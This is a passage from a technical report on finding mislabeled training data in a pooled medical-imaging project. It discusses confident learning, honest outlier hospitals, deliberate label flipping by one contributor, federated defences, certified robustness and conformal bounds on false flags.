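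The second test used social media posts with two labels each. One came from asking people directly whether the post was hate speech, and the other, which served as the truth, combined answers about eight aspects of the post. The researchers grouped the posts by the sexuality, race or gender of the people targeted. DeCoLe found a larger share of the wrong labels than any other method in every group except posts about men, where it came second. The study's four measures do not include the precision of the flags, which matters most to hospitals that would remove flagged records without review.

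DeCoLe also needs a lot of data. The hate-speech test included only groups with at least 3,000 posts, and Hospital C has 2,000 scans in total. Splitting the pool leaves fewer examples of each rare class in each group. If the 198 scans labeled rare came equally from five makes of scanner, the rare-class threshold for each make would be an average over about 40 scans. Someone also has to name the groups in advance. If the errors follow a feature that nobody recorded, the software can't split the data by it.

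### Honest hospitals with unusual patients

A hospital can itself be such a group. Suppose Hospital C treats many patients with a condition that gives benign lesions jagged edges, and every label at all three hospitals is right:

| | Jagged lesions | Malignant among them | Smooth lesions | Malignant among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A and B | 2,000 | 1,900 | 6,000 | 120 |
| Hospital C | 200 | 20 | 1,800 | 36 |

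A pooled model whose only input is the lesion's edge gives every jagged lesion a malignant probability of 1,920/2,200, or 0.87. This is above the malignant threshold of 0.81, so confident learning flags Hospital C's 180 jagged benign lesions. It also flags the smooth malignant lesions, and with these included, the false-flag rate is 10.8% at Hospital C and 2.8% at the other two. If the program removes the flagged scans, all the remaining jagged lesions are malignant. The final model will then classify Hospital C's jagged lesions as malignant, although nine in ten are benign.

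A different scanner could have the same effect by making smooth edges look jagged. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, a paper on fairness, likewise cautions that low self-confidence does not always indicate a label error.

A model trained only on Hospital C's scans would give its jagged lesions a benign probability of 0.90, and Cleanlab would not flag the 180 labels. But if Hospital C's doctors were wrong and those lesions were malignant, the separate model would learn the mistake and miss all 180 errors, while the pooled model would catch them. The scans and recorded labels are the same in both cases, so choosing between a pooled and a separate model means assuming either that Hospital C's lesions are unusual or that its labels are wrong. Giving a pooled model the hospital's name as an input has the same drawback, because the model can then learn each hospital's labeling habits,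 including its mistakes.

Wen and colleagues found the same difficulty in federated experiments. When sites held very different mixtures of classes, detection based on loss marked many correct labels as wrong. They attribute this to rare classes and to data that look different from the rest, which can raise the loss just as a wrong label does. Early training on wrong labels can also distort the features that later steps depend on.

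Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier federated method that used confident learning's counts for ignoring differences between sites. Their method, FedEFC, keeps separate counts for each site to capture those differences. Their tests measure the accuracy of the final model, so they don't show how many correct labels each site would lose. The simulated sites also held different mixes of classes drawn from the same set of photos. A hospital with different equipment or patients poses a harder problem, because its images of a given class also differ from those at other sites.

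Some defenses against unreliable sites evaluate each site as a whole. Krum, one of several that Jiang and colleagues describe, compares the models the sites send in and adopts the one closest to its nearest neighbors. If Hospitals A and B have similar patients and Hospital C's patients differ, Krum would not select Hospital C's model even if all its labels were right.

### A different population or a different definition

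Hospital C's labels may also stand out because its doctors define "malignant" differently. Suppose Hospital A labels borderline lesions benign, Hospital B labels them malignant, and Hospital A supplies nine of them for every one from Hospital B. The pooled model gives such lesions a benign probability of about 0.90, so Hospital B's labels look suspect because its convention is less common in the pool. But if the project had adopted Hospital B's definition, Hospital A's labels would be the wrong ones.

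Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky separate two problems that can look alike in the data. In the first, everyone agrees on what to record, but the measurement is less accurate for some people. Pulse oximeters, for example, overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, and they miss low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. In the second, the data record something other than what the project needs. Some American health systems used the cost of care to estimate medical need, which understated the needs of Black patients, who had often received less care for the same illness.

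For the hospitals, the distinction determines whether a label is wrong and what to do about it:

| Why Hospital C's labels stand out | Are they wrong? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients or scanners | No | Keep them, and let the model account for the difference |
| A faulty test or a habitual mistake | Yes | Correct or remove them |
| A different definition | Only if the project uses another definition | Convert them to the shared definition |

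The last two rows probably both apply to the hate-speech experiment. People who answer a direct question about hate speech may overlook something, or they may use a narrower definition than the one used for the eight-part measure.

Definitions are the easiest of the three to reconcile without opening any scans. Before the data are sealed, the hospitals can compare their written labeling rules and agree on one set. If each record also includes a pathology grade, every hospital can derive its labels from the grade with the same program. If Hospital B recorded only "malignant", the project can't separate that hospital's borderline cases afterward and may have to adopt its broader definition or leave out its malignant labels.

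## Deliberate label flipping by one contributor

A hospital that flips labels on purpose may not stand out from the others, and an honest one may stand out because its patients, equipment or definitions are different. Doctors' mistakes tend to fall on scans that are hard to read, but a contributor that flips labels on purpose can choose any records, including the clearest ones. Such flips break the class-conditional noise assumption that confident learning's guarantees depend on.

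The contributor may also know how the detector works. In the sealed project it does, because the hospitals agree on the program and check its hash before they send any scans. They can still keep the random seed unpredictable by having the enclave draw it after all the records have arrived. No hospital can then simulate the exact run in advance, and the enclave can store the seed so that the run is repeatable.

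### One hospital of three calls its cancers benign

Suppose the three hospitals supply 2,000 scans each, half of them malignant. Hospital C labels all 1,000 of its malignant scans benign, and every other label is right, so one label in six is wrong. Whether confident learning detects the false labels depends on whether the model can tell Hospital C's scans from the others'.

If scans from different hospitals look alike, the model can't distinguish malignant scans by hospital. Two thirds of the malignant scans are labeled malignant, so an ideal model gives each of them a malignant probability of 2/3. The malignant threshold is the average malignant probability of the scans labeled malignant. All of those scans are malignant, so the threshold is also 2/3. The benign threshold is (3,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 1/3)/4,000, or about 0.83. Each flipped scan reaches the malignant threshold, and its benign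 probability of 1/3 is well below the benign threshold, so in theory confident learning flags all 1,000 flipped scans and no others.

But every flipped scan sits exactly on the threshold of 2/3. A real model's probabilities scatter around that value, so about half of the flipped scans fall below it and drop out of the confident joint. The off-diagonal rule then catches about 500 flips. After calibration, prune by noise rate catches about 571. The estimated noise rate is 9.5% instead of 16.7%.

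The same thing happens whenever all the errors are in one direction, because then no mislabeled benign scans lower the malignant threshold. Ordinary mistakes in the other direction would help a little. If doctors at all three hospitals also labeled 4% of benign scans malignant, the threshold would fall to 0.63.

Simpler detectors do better here. The flipped scans' malignant probabilities are near 0.67, well above one half, so plain disagreement between label and prediction flags nearly all of them. Ranking by loss also works, since the flipped labels have a loss of about 1.10, compared with 0.41 for correct "malignant" labels and almost 0 for correct "benign" ones. The flips also do limited harm, because even a model trained on all of them would assign every malignant scan a higher probability of "malignant" than of "benign".

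If Hospital C's scans are recognizable, however, perhaps because its scanner produces a coarser image, the model can learn that a certain kind of lesion is malignant except on coarse images, where everything is benign. It then gives every recorded label a probability of 1, so both thresholds are 1 and confident learning flags nothing. Cross-validation doesn't help, because each model still trains on most of Hospital C's flipped scans and learns the same exception. The program reports a noise rate of 0% and perfect accuracy on held-out scans, but the released model misses every cancer on images like Hospital C's. If the model could recognize only half of Hospital C's malignant scans, the off-diagonal rule would catch about a quarter of the flips.

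### Judging each hospital by the others

The program can avoid learning Hospital C's exception by checking that hospital's labels with a model trained only on Hospitals A and B. It likewise checks B's labels with a model trained on A and C, and A's with a model trained on B and C. This is cross-validation with each hospital as a fold. Training the three models takes as much computation as two full training runs, compared with four for five ordinary folds. With the hospitals' original 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 scans, the computation would be the same, but the model used to check Hospital A's labels would learn from only half the pool.

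The model trained on Hospitals A and B learns only from correct labels, so it gives Hospital C's malignant scans a malignant probability of 1. The other two models each learn from Hospital C and one honest hospital, so if the scans look alike, they give malignant scans a probability of 0.5, which becomes the malignant threshold. The flipped scans now exceed this threshold by a wide margin, so ordinary scatter no longer hides them. Confident learning does not flag the correct labels at Hospitals A and B, because the malignant scans there have a benign probability of 0.5, below the benign threshold of 0.75.

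| How the program judges Hospital C's flipped scans | Their malignant probability | Malignant threshold | Flips caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, scans look alike | 0.67 | 0.67 | About half |
| Pooled model, scans recognizable | 0 | 1 | None |
| Model trained on Hospitals A and B only | 1 | 0.5 | All |

An honest hospital could produce the same numbers as a cheating one. Suppose the lesions that Hospitals A and B call malignant are all of a slow-growing type that pathologists have reclassified as benign, and only Hospital C has updated its records. The scans and recorded labels are the same as in the cheating case, so the probabilities and flags are too. But now all 1,000 flags are wrong, and removing the flagged scans discards the only up-to-date labels for that type of lesion. A model trained without images from Hospital C's scanner may also misread them, which would make correct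 labels look suspect.

### Two, three or many contributors

The number of contributors affects how much the comparison reveals. The table shows the average self-confidence of each contributor's labels under a model trained on all the other contributors' data. As before, half of each contributor's scans are malignant, all the scans look alike, and a dishonest contributor labels all of its malignant scans benign.

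| Contributors | Honest contributor's average | Dishonest contributor's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one dishonest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3, one dishonest | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3, two dishonest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20, one dishonest | 0.97 | 0.50 |

With two hospitals, a model trained on either one's labels makes the other's look equally unreliable. The program can report the conflict but can't determine which hospital's labels are wrong. With three, two hospitals can form a majority, but if both flip labels or use the same outdated definition, the third will look like the outlier.

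Twenty contributors give a much steadier standard, since one of them hardly affects the models used to check the rest. The program can also measure how much contributors normally differ. If the honest averages range from 0.90 to 0.97 because of differences in patients and equipment, a dishonest contributor could probably flip about 5% of its labels without standing out. That would be 0.25% of all labels in a pool of 20 equal contributors, compared with 1.7% in a pool of three. A larger pool therefore limits how much flipping can go unnoticed, but it can't show whether an unusual contributor is dishonest or honest but different.

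### When wrong labels have the low losses

Hospital C's flips follow a crude rule. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) showed that a more careful choice of wrong labels, designed to make training fail, can defeat detectors that rely on early losses. These labels tend to fall on typical images, far from the boundary between classes, and to form clusters that a network can learn as a pattern.

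This reverses the usual order of learning. When the researchers changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the network fitted the wrong labels first. After five epochs, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the right ones, and the two groups then became nearly indistinguishable. A method that keeps low-loss records would therefore keep many of the wrong labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods for training with wrong labels, and accuracy fell for all of them. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, as average test accuracy (%) over the last ten epochs. "Image-dependent" errors occur mainly on images near a class boundary, as many human mistakes do.

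| Method | 40% random flips | 40% image-dependent | 20% BadLabel | 40% BadLabel | 60% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.8 | 74.1 | 75.3 | 55.7 | 35.7 |
| Co-teaching | 84.7 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 55.5 | 13.0 |
| DivideMix | 94.7 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 16.2 |
| ProMix | 96.9 | 91.0 | 94.6 | 44.1 | 21.3 |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.7 | 89.2 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 73.3 |

ProMix, which also selects records it classifies as clean, performed well with 20% BadLabel errors but worse than ordinary training at 40%. At 60%, all three older selection methods in the table performed worse than ordinary training.

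The last row shows the researchers' own defense, which relies on their observation that the wrong labels are fragile despite their low losses. After a few epochs, the software shifts every recorded label slightly in the direction that raises its loss. The losses of wrong labels rise more than those of right ones, so a two-component mixture can separate them again. The software then trains as the original DivideMix does, treating the suspect records as unlabeled images. It shifts the labels only once because the researchers found the step hard to control later in training.

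Robust DivideMix also checks whether the losses form two groups. If the mixture model takes too long to converge, the software keeps its previous selection of clean records. The hospitals could run a similar check inside the enclave, since it needs no verified labels. A failed fit would be a sign that the losses do not separate right labels from wrong ones, but it wouldn't show why.

The defense, Robust DivideMix, was less accurate than existing methods in some settings. With 40% paired flips it reached 84.0%, while the original DivideMix reached 93.5%. On CIFAR-100 it was no better than DivideMix at 20% BadLabel errors, and at 40% it reached 45.3%, while an older method called RoG reached 58.6%. It led only at the higher noise rates, where its accuracy was still low (35.9% with 60% errors).

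Hospital C would also have less power than the researchers in these experiments, who could change any label in the dataset. It can change only its own labels, which make up a third of the pool if the hospitals contribute equally. The 11 methods did not include confident learning, so its recall on deliberately flipped labels remains unknown.

### A small number of flips

A contributor may be able to damage a model by flipping only a few labels. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studied logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights each input feature. Flipping 0.1% of the labels at each training step lowered accuracy by about 6%, and flipping 25% reduced the model to random guessing.

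This attacker was unusually powerful because it could see the whole model and choose new labels to flip at every step. In a sealed pool, each contributor submits its labels once, before training begins. The 6% figure therefore comes from a worse situation than the hospitals face. That situation is closer to federated learning, where a site keeps its own records and could change them between rounds.

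El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also distinguished the share of records an attacker controls from the share of those records whose labels it flips. For the same total number of flips, an attacker that controlled more records did more damage because it had more records to choose from. By this measure, a hospital that supplies half the pool and flips 2% of its labels is a greater risk than one that supplies a tenth and flips 10%, although both flip 1% of the pool's labels.

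*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) describes FLORAL, a method meant to make a model less sensitive to such flips. It uses a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training records. In each round, FLORAL finds the records with the most influence on the boundary, flips some of their labels and adjusts the model. The boundary gradually depends less on any single label.

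They tested FLORAL on film reviews with flipped labels on influential records. These are the best accuracies that each method reached, in percent:

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain support vector machine | RoBERTa (a language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 |
| 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| 40% | 86.4 | 85.7 | 77.9 |

Most of the advantage over RoBERTa comes from the support vector machine, since FLORAL adds less than one point to it. FLORAL helped more on an artificial dataset with two input features. With a quarter of the labels flipped, it reached 80.1%, compared with 75.3% for the plain support vector machine.

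FLORAL is a way to train a model, and it would make a poor detector because it cleaned only 25–35% of the flipped labels. Bal and colleagues also tested it against three published attacks, but they caution that it may work less well against others.

### Defenses that judge whole contributors

Another approach is to look for dishonest contributors instead of wrong labels. Most such defenses come from federated learning. Their reported success depends heavily on how many contributors were dishonest, whether all contributors had similar data, and whether the attacker tried to avoid detection.

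*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method now called LFighter. In one experiment, a site trained on its CIFAR-10 images with the original labels, then trained again with its cats labeled as dogs. The directions of the two model updates, each with about 11 million numbers, were only 0.4 degrees apart, but the parts that feed the "cat" and "dog" outputs were 115 degrees apart. LFighter therefore finds the two classes whose outputs show the most conflict, sorts the sites into two groups by those parts of their updates, and drops the group that is smaller or whose members are more alike.

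LFighter worked with up to half of the sites dishonest, on both even and mildly uneven data. With some changes, it also worked on handwritten digits when each site had only one class. The attackers always relabeled one fixed class as another and made no attempt to hide.

The method would not suit three hospitals. On even or mildly uneven data, it always forms two groups and drops one. With three hospitals, one would be alone in its group, and the published scoring formula would drop it even if all three were honest. Looking at only part of the output layer also gains nothing when there are only two classes, because every output is relevant to the flip.

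*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler signal. Software at each site measures how often the shared model agrees with that site's labels and reports the result to the server. The server lowers a site's trust score when its agreement is below average, and excludes the site after six rounds with a very low score. In the digit and CIFAR-10 tests, 40% of the sites were dishonest, and the data was spread across sites either evenly or mildly unevenly. When the flipping continued throughout training, AntiFLipper found every dishonest site and excluded no honest ones.

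If Hospital C flips all its malignant labels and its scans look like the others', the shared model agrees with 50% of its labels and with all of the labels at Hospitals A and B. This gap in agreement is a strong signal, and with the published settings the server would exclude Hospital C after about 40 rounds. But trust falls with the square of the gap. If Hospital C flipped only 100 labels, the model would agree with 95% of its labels, and exclusion would take more than 3,000 rounds. If the model could tell Hospital C's scans from the others', it would learn the flipped labels and there would be no gap.

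Rahman and colleagues say they did not test partial flips or attackers who work together. In two further tests, the flipping began halfway through training or recurred every 15 rounds, but the attackers did not adapt to the detector. They also assume that a protected program, perhaps in an enclave, measures and reports the agreement. They acknowledge that an honest site with very unusual data may look the same as a dishonest one.

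*Confident federated learning to tackle label flipped data poisoning attacks* (Ovi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) introduced confident federated learning, which runs confident learning at each site and removes the suspect records before training. *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Ovi and Gangopadhyay, 2025) tested a later version by flipping labels at a few of 15 sites. The method detected 88% of the flipped labels among handwritten digits and 86% among pictures of clothing, with about 5% false positives.

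Confident learning stops working when more than about 35% of a site's labels are flipped, because the site's own model then learns the flips. Hospital C, with all its malignant scans labeled benign, would have only one recorded class, so its local model would learn to call every scan benign and the check would flag nothing. The method can protect an honest hospital whose records an intruder has partly altered, but a dishonest hospital could skip the check unless an enclave enforced it.

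Ovi and Gangopadhyay therefore add a second check. For every record, each site sends the server the label and a compressed summary of the features, and the server looks for sites whose classes are in unusual positions. In their example, two of four sites had bad data, and both stood out clearly. This check would reveal the label of every scan to the server, so the hospitals could use it only inside the enclave.

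| Defense | Dishonest sites tested | Uneven data | Attacker adapted to the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFighter | 0–50% of 20 or 100 | Mild, and one class per site for digits | No |
| AntiFLipper | 40% of 20 or 100 | Mild | No, though the timing varied |
| Confident federated learning, label check | A few of 15 | Not reported | No |

One dishonest hospital among three is 33% of the contributors. LFighter's tests included dishonest shares just below and above 33%, but AntiFLipper's used only 40%. Both sets of experiments also had at least 20 sites, so each defense could compare each dishonest site with many honest ones. Tests with fixed flips are also common in other papers. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), for example, the dishonest sites reverse the order of the class numbers, which swaps every label in a two-class problem.

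Defenses that otherwise work well can fail when data are uneven across sites. In the AntiFLipper experiments, FLAME, which groups similar updates and adds noise, averaged 67.3% accuracy on evenly divided CIFAR-10 images but 37.8% on mildly uneven ones. Plain averaging, with no defense, scored 51.0% on the uneven data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, had already found that existing defenses which held up on even data failed on uneven data, in tests with 20 sites, a quarter of them dishonest. Their remedy is for the server to test each site's model on a clean dataset, but the hospitals don't have one.

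The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) warns that removing outliers can exclude honest sites when data are very uneven. It recommends limiting how far updates can change the model and using cautious thresholds if the server has no trusted data similar to the records the model will be used on. For the hospitals, limiting each contributor's influence is probably safer than automatic exclusion, because a mistaken exclusion could remove a third of the pool.

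Overall accuracy is also a poor indicator of label flipping. When Ovi and Gangopadhyay made half the sites dishonest on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy fell by only 0.06, while performance on the two affected classes fell much further.

### What a certificate guarantees

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) write in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that defenses based on rules of thumb have often failed once attackers adapted to them. A certificate instead proves that a particular prediction would stay the same no matter which training labels someone changed, up to a certain number.

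One way to obtain a certificate is to divide the training records into separate groups, train a model on each and let the models vote. The software must form the groups without using the labels, so that a flip can't move a record from one group to another. Each flip then affects only one model. With two classes, the number of flips that the vote can withstand is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - s}{2} \right\rfloor$$

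Here $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winning class, $n_2$ is the number for the other class, and $s$ is 1 if a tie would go to the other class and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the program divides 10,000 scans into 100 groups, and the models vote 80 to 20 that a new scan is malignant. If ties go to benign, $r$ is (80 − 20 − 1)/2, rounded down to 29. Changing any 29 labels leaves at least 51 votes for malignant. The guarantee also covers flips already in the data, so if the pool contains at most 29 flipped labels, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them.

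The formula assumes that a single flip can always change the vote of a group's model, which is usually too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many flips each model can withstand. If every model in the example needed at least three flips to change its vote, reversing the result would take at least 90 flips, and the certificate would rise from 29 to 89. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 groups certified up to 26.5% more flips for the median test image than the older formula did with 1,000 groups.

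Mohgaonkar and colleagues' exact calculation for individual networks applies to infinitely wide ones, which are mathematically equivalent to a simpler type of classifier. An earlier paper, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), uses the same equivalence, but they report that its method is practical only for datasets with a few hundred training records.

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a classifier that bases each prediction on training sets with random changes to the labels. If nearly all of these sets lead to the same prediction, a few more flips can't change it. The table gives results for telling handwritten 1s from 7s with 13,007 training images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the prediction is both correct and guaranteed not to change under a given number of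 label flips.

| Labels flipped | Certified accuracy | Ordinary classifier under the paper's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 89.2% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 74.7% | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.3% | 15.0% |
| 2,000 | 40.9% | 0.7% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy by about five points when there is hardly any flipping, and it becomes valuable between 100 and 500 flips. Even the last row covers only 15% of the labels, slightly less than the 16.7% that Hospital C flipped in the three-hospital example.

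A limit on individual flips is therefore a weak defense against a hospital that flips many labels. If the 100 groups each contained scans from all three hospitals, Hospital C could affect every model, and a certificate for 29 flips would not cover 1,000. The program could instead make each hospital its own group, so one hospital controls only one vote. The formula then counts dishonest hospitals instead of flipped labels. With ties going to benign, a 3–0 vote for malignant withstands one dishonest hospital, and a 2–1 vote withstands none.

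This still gives the hospitals little protection where they need it most. Hospital C's model calls every scan benign, so the vote on a typical cancer is 2–1. The majority is right, but its certificate is zero. With 20 equal hospitals, one of them dishonest, the vote would be 19–1, which withstands eight dishonest hospitals. However, each model learns from only one hospital's scans, so a small hospital's model may be poor.

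A certified prediction can also be wrong. If all 20 hospitals used the same outdated definition of "malignant", they could vote 20–0 for the wrong class, and that vote would have the strongest possible certificate.

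## Testing the flags without looking at the records

Nobody can open a flagged scan to check its label, but the agreed program can test the detector on scans whose correct labels are known. It can also compare the flags with evidence the detector didn't use, such as another hospital's diagnosis of the same lesion.

### Planted errors

To estimate recall, the program changes some labels on purpose, runs the whole detector and counts how many of the changed labels the detector flags. It restores the original labels before training the final model. If the program changes 100 labels and the detector flags 90 of them, the estimated recall is 90%, although with so few changed labels the true recall could easily be from 82% to 95%.

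Planting more errors at once gives a more precise estimate but changes the data. Planting 500 errors among 10,000 scans would raise label noise from 5% to nearly 10%, which shifts the class thresholds and gives the model worse labels to learn from. The program can instead plant 100 errors at a time and repeat the test on different scans, but it must retrain the detector's models each time.

Planting works best on scans with verified labels. If the program picks scans at random from a pool with 5% noise and two classes, about 5 of the 100 changes will turn a wrong label into the right one. The program can correct for this. Let $m$ be the share of changed labels that the detector flags and $r$ the share of unchanged labels that it flags. With noise rate $\rho$, recall $R$ and false-flag rate $F$,

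$$m = (1-\rho)R + \rho F, \qquad r = \rho R + (1-\rho)F, \qquad \text{so}\quad R = m + r - F$$

If the detector has a false-flag rate of 2% and flags 85.6% of the changed labels and 6.4% of the others, its recall is 90%. This assumes that recall doesn't differ between benign and malignant scans, and that the false-flag rate doesn't either.

A bigger problem is that people make most of their mistakes on hard scans, while randomly planted errors fall mostly on easy ones. The best all-round score in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* missed 7% of random flips but 23% of the milder human mistakes. The figures in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* imply that confident learning caught 97% of the random flips in CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, but only 82% of the mistakes when human annotators had mislabeled 17% of the images.

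Planted errors can imitate human mistakes more closely. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* trains a classifier and moves labels more often between the classes that the classifier confuses. Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *GraphCleaner*, use a similar method for networks of linked records, such as papers that cite one another. They use confident learning's thresholds to estimate a transition matrix (how often each class is mislabeled as each other class), plant errors at those rates and train a detector to recognize them.

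In one test of the detector, errors always moved a class's labels to one particular other class. On the Computers dataset, the detector reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.47 when trained on random flips. On random errors, the detector trained on random flips did slightly better. But the transition matrix comes from errors that a model could already detect, so the planted errors will under-represent those it tends to miss.

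When scans are labeled either benign or malignant, a planted error can only switch one label to the other, so the program can make the test more realistic only by choosing which scans to mislabel. It could measure recall separately on clear and borderline scans. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the planted errors on clear scans and 60% on borderline ones, and a tenth of all scans are borderline. Planting errors at random would then give a recall of about 92%. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 62% of the mistakes fell on difficult images. If the same share of the program's real mistakes are on borderline scans, the detector's recall on real mistakes is about 73%.

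*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) also measures recall separately for different kinds of error. It studies datasets extracted from scientific papers. Nobody knows which values in those datasets are wrong, so the researchers built an artificial literature and planted seven kinds of error in it. Their combined detector caught 81% of the errors overall. It caught every unit or scale error, but only 78% of the errors copied from one paper to another.

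Tests with planted errors reveal little about precision, because a flagged label that nobody changed may be a real mistake. Researchers with access to the data can check. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), Li, Xiong and Hooi did so after their tests on planted errors. They read the 30 most suspicious records in each of four datasets and judged 39% of them clearly or probably mislabeled.

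### Records known to be right

Estimating the false-flag rate requires records whose labels are known to be correct. For the hospitals, these could be scans whose labels match a biopsy result, which the program can check without showing anyone the scan. These scans must go through the same cross-validation as the rest, and the share that the detector flags is the estimated false-flag rate.

The hospitals can't take this rate from another dataset, since confident learning flagged 0.3% of the original labels in CIFAR-10 but 4.6% in CIFAR-100. They also can't take the verified scans from elsewhere unless those scans resemble their own. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compared the noise rate that confident learning estimated from held-out images with the true rate in the training data. Adding visual noise to the held-out images, without changing any labels, made the estimate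 up to 10 points too high on CIFAR-10 and moved it by 5 to 29 points on CIFAR-100. A different scanner could have a similar effect.

Scans of biopsied lesions are not a random sample either. Doctors order a biopsy when a lesion looks suspicious, so the benign lesions in this group look more malignant than most, and the detector will probably flag them more often. A collection of textbook cases would have the opposite bias and overstate the detector's accuracy. Neither set would reveal a contributor that labels its verified scans correctly and flips the labels on others.

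### From the share flagged to the noise rate

With estimates of recall and the false-flag rate, the hospitals can work out how many labels are wrong. The share of scans that the detector flags is again $r = \rho R + (1-\rho)F$, which gives a noise rate of

$$\rho = \frac{r - F}{R - F}$$

Precision is then

$$P = \frac{\rho R}{r} = \frac{1 - F/r}{1 - F/R}$$

Suppose the detector flags 5% of the scans:

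| Estimated recall | Estimated false-flag rate | Noise rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 5.2% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 1.8% | 21% |

Precision depends almost entirely on the false-flag rate, because $F/R$ is small when the detector is good. An error in the estimated recall therefore mainly affects the noise rate. For example, in the CIFAR-10 set where 17% of the labels were human mistakes, confident learning flagged 14.4% of the images, with a false-flag rate of about 1%. Its actual recall was 82%, but an estimate from random flips would have been 97%. With that estimate, the formula gives a noise rate of 14.0%, which is too low, but still gives the correct precision of 94%.

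Precision matters more to hospitals deciding whether to remove or switch labels, so verified scans are more useful to them than planted errors. But they need many verified scans. If the detector flags 20 of 1,000 verified scans, the false-flag rate is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%. If it flags 5% of all scans and has a recall of 0.9, precision could be anywhere from 39% to 77%. With only 100 verified scans, the false-flag rate could still be 3% even if the detector flagged none of them.

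The estimated noise rate can also be negative if the detector flags a larger share of the verified scans than of the whole pool. Chance can cause this when there are few verified scans. Otherwise, it means the verified scans are harder than the rest.

Both rates can differ between classes, so the program should do the calculation separately for each recorded label. For the rare tumor, it needs enough verified scans from a class with only about 100 true cases.

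### Bounding the share of false flags

The program can use verified records to choose a cutoff that keeps the expected share of false flags below a target, instead of fixing a cutoff and then estimating its precision. Statisticians call this conformal selection. It works with any detector that gives each record a suspicion score.

Suppose the hospitals have 999 scans with verified labels. For each of the 10,000 sealed scans, the program counts the verified scans with a suspicion score at least as high, adds 1 and divides by 1,000. The result is the sealed scan's conformal p-value. If the scan's label is right, its score should be equally likely to take any rank among the verified ones, so its p-value has at most a 0.6% chance of being 0.006 or less.

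A cutoff of 0.006 would produce at most about 60 false flags among 10,000 scans. If 300 scans fall below it, at most about 20% of those flags are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, finds the highest cutoff that keeps this percentage within the target.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) finds abnormal records by using known normal ones in the same way. It also derives an upper limit on a detector's false-positive rate at every cutoff, which would suit hospitals that want to choose the cutoff themselves. An appendix to *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) describes a variant for two-class problems.

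The procedure is less useful when the calibration set (the verified records) is small. With 99 verified scans, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, which allows for 100 false flags. To meet a 20% target for false flags, at least 500 sealed scans would have to score higher than every verified scan. If only 100 labels in the pool were wrong, the program would probably flag nothing.

The bound also requires the verified and sealed records to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Suppose all the verified scans come from Hospital A, and Hospital C's coarser images give correct labels higher suspicion scores. At the cutoff of 0.006, the detector still flags 0.6% of the correct labels among the 8,000 scans from Hospitals A and B, or about 48, but it flags 3% of those among Hospital C's 2,000 scans, or about 60. If it flags 300 scans in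 total, about 36% of the flags are false, above the 20% target.

Even when the records are exchangeable, the guarantee applies to the average share of false flags over many possible samples. The hospitals will run the program once, and the share in that run could be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share in a single selection.

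Several recent papers apply conformal methods to labels, but most address a different problem. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Conformal Labeling, which decides which machine labels to accept. People first label a small random sample. The method then accepts a new machine label only if the machine was unusually certain compared with the cases it got wrong in that sample. On a set of hard math problems with a 5% error target, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for an earlier method.

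Conformal Labeling finds correct machine labels instead of wrong recorded ones. The hospitals could use it to let the program replace a flagged label only when the new label is reliable enough. They would need verified scans that resemble the flagged ones, because the flagged scans are the ones the program would relabel.

GraphCleaner guarantees a limit on the probability that its detector flags a correctly labeled record, using only the suspicion scores and the noise rate. For 10,000 records with 5% noise and a limit of 2%, the formula sets the cutoff at the 9,811th-lowest score, so the detector flags the 189 records above it. Two percent of the 9,500 correct labels is 190, so the limit would hold even if all 189 flagged records were correctly labeled.

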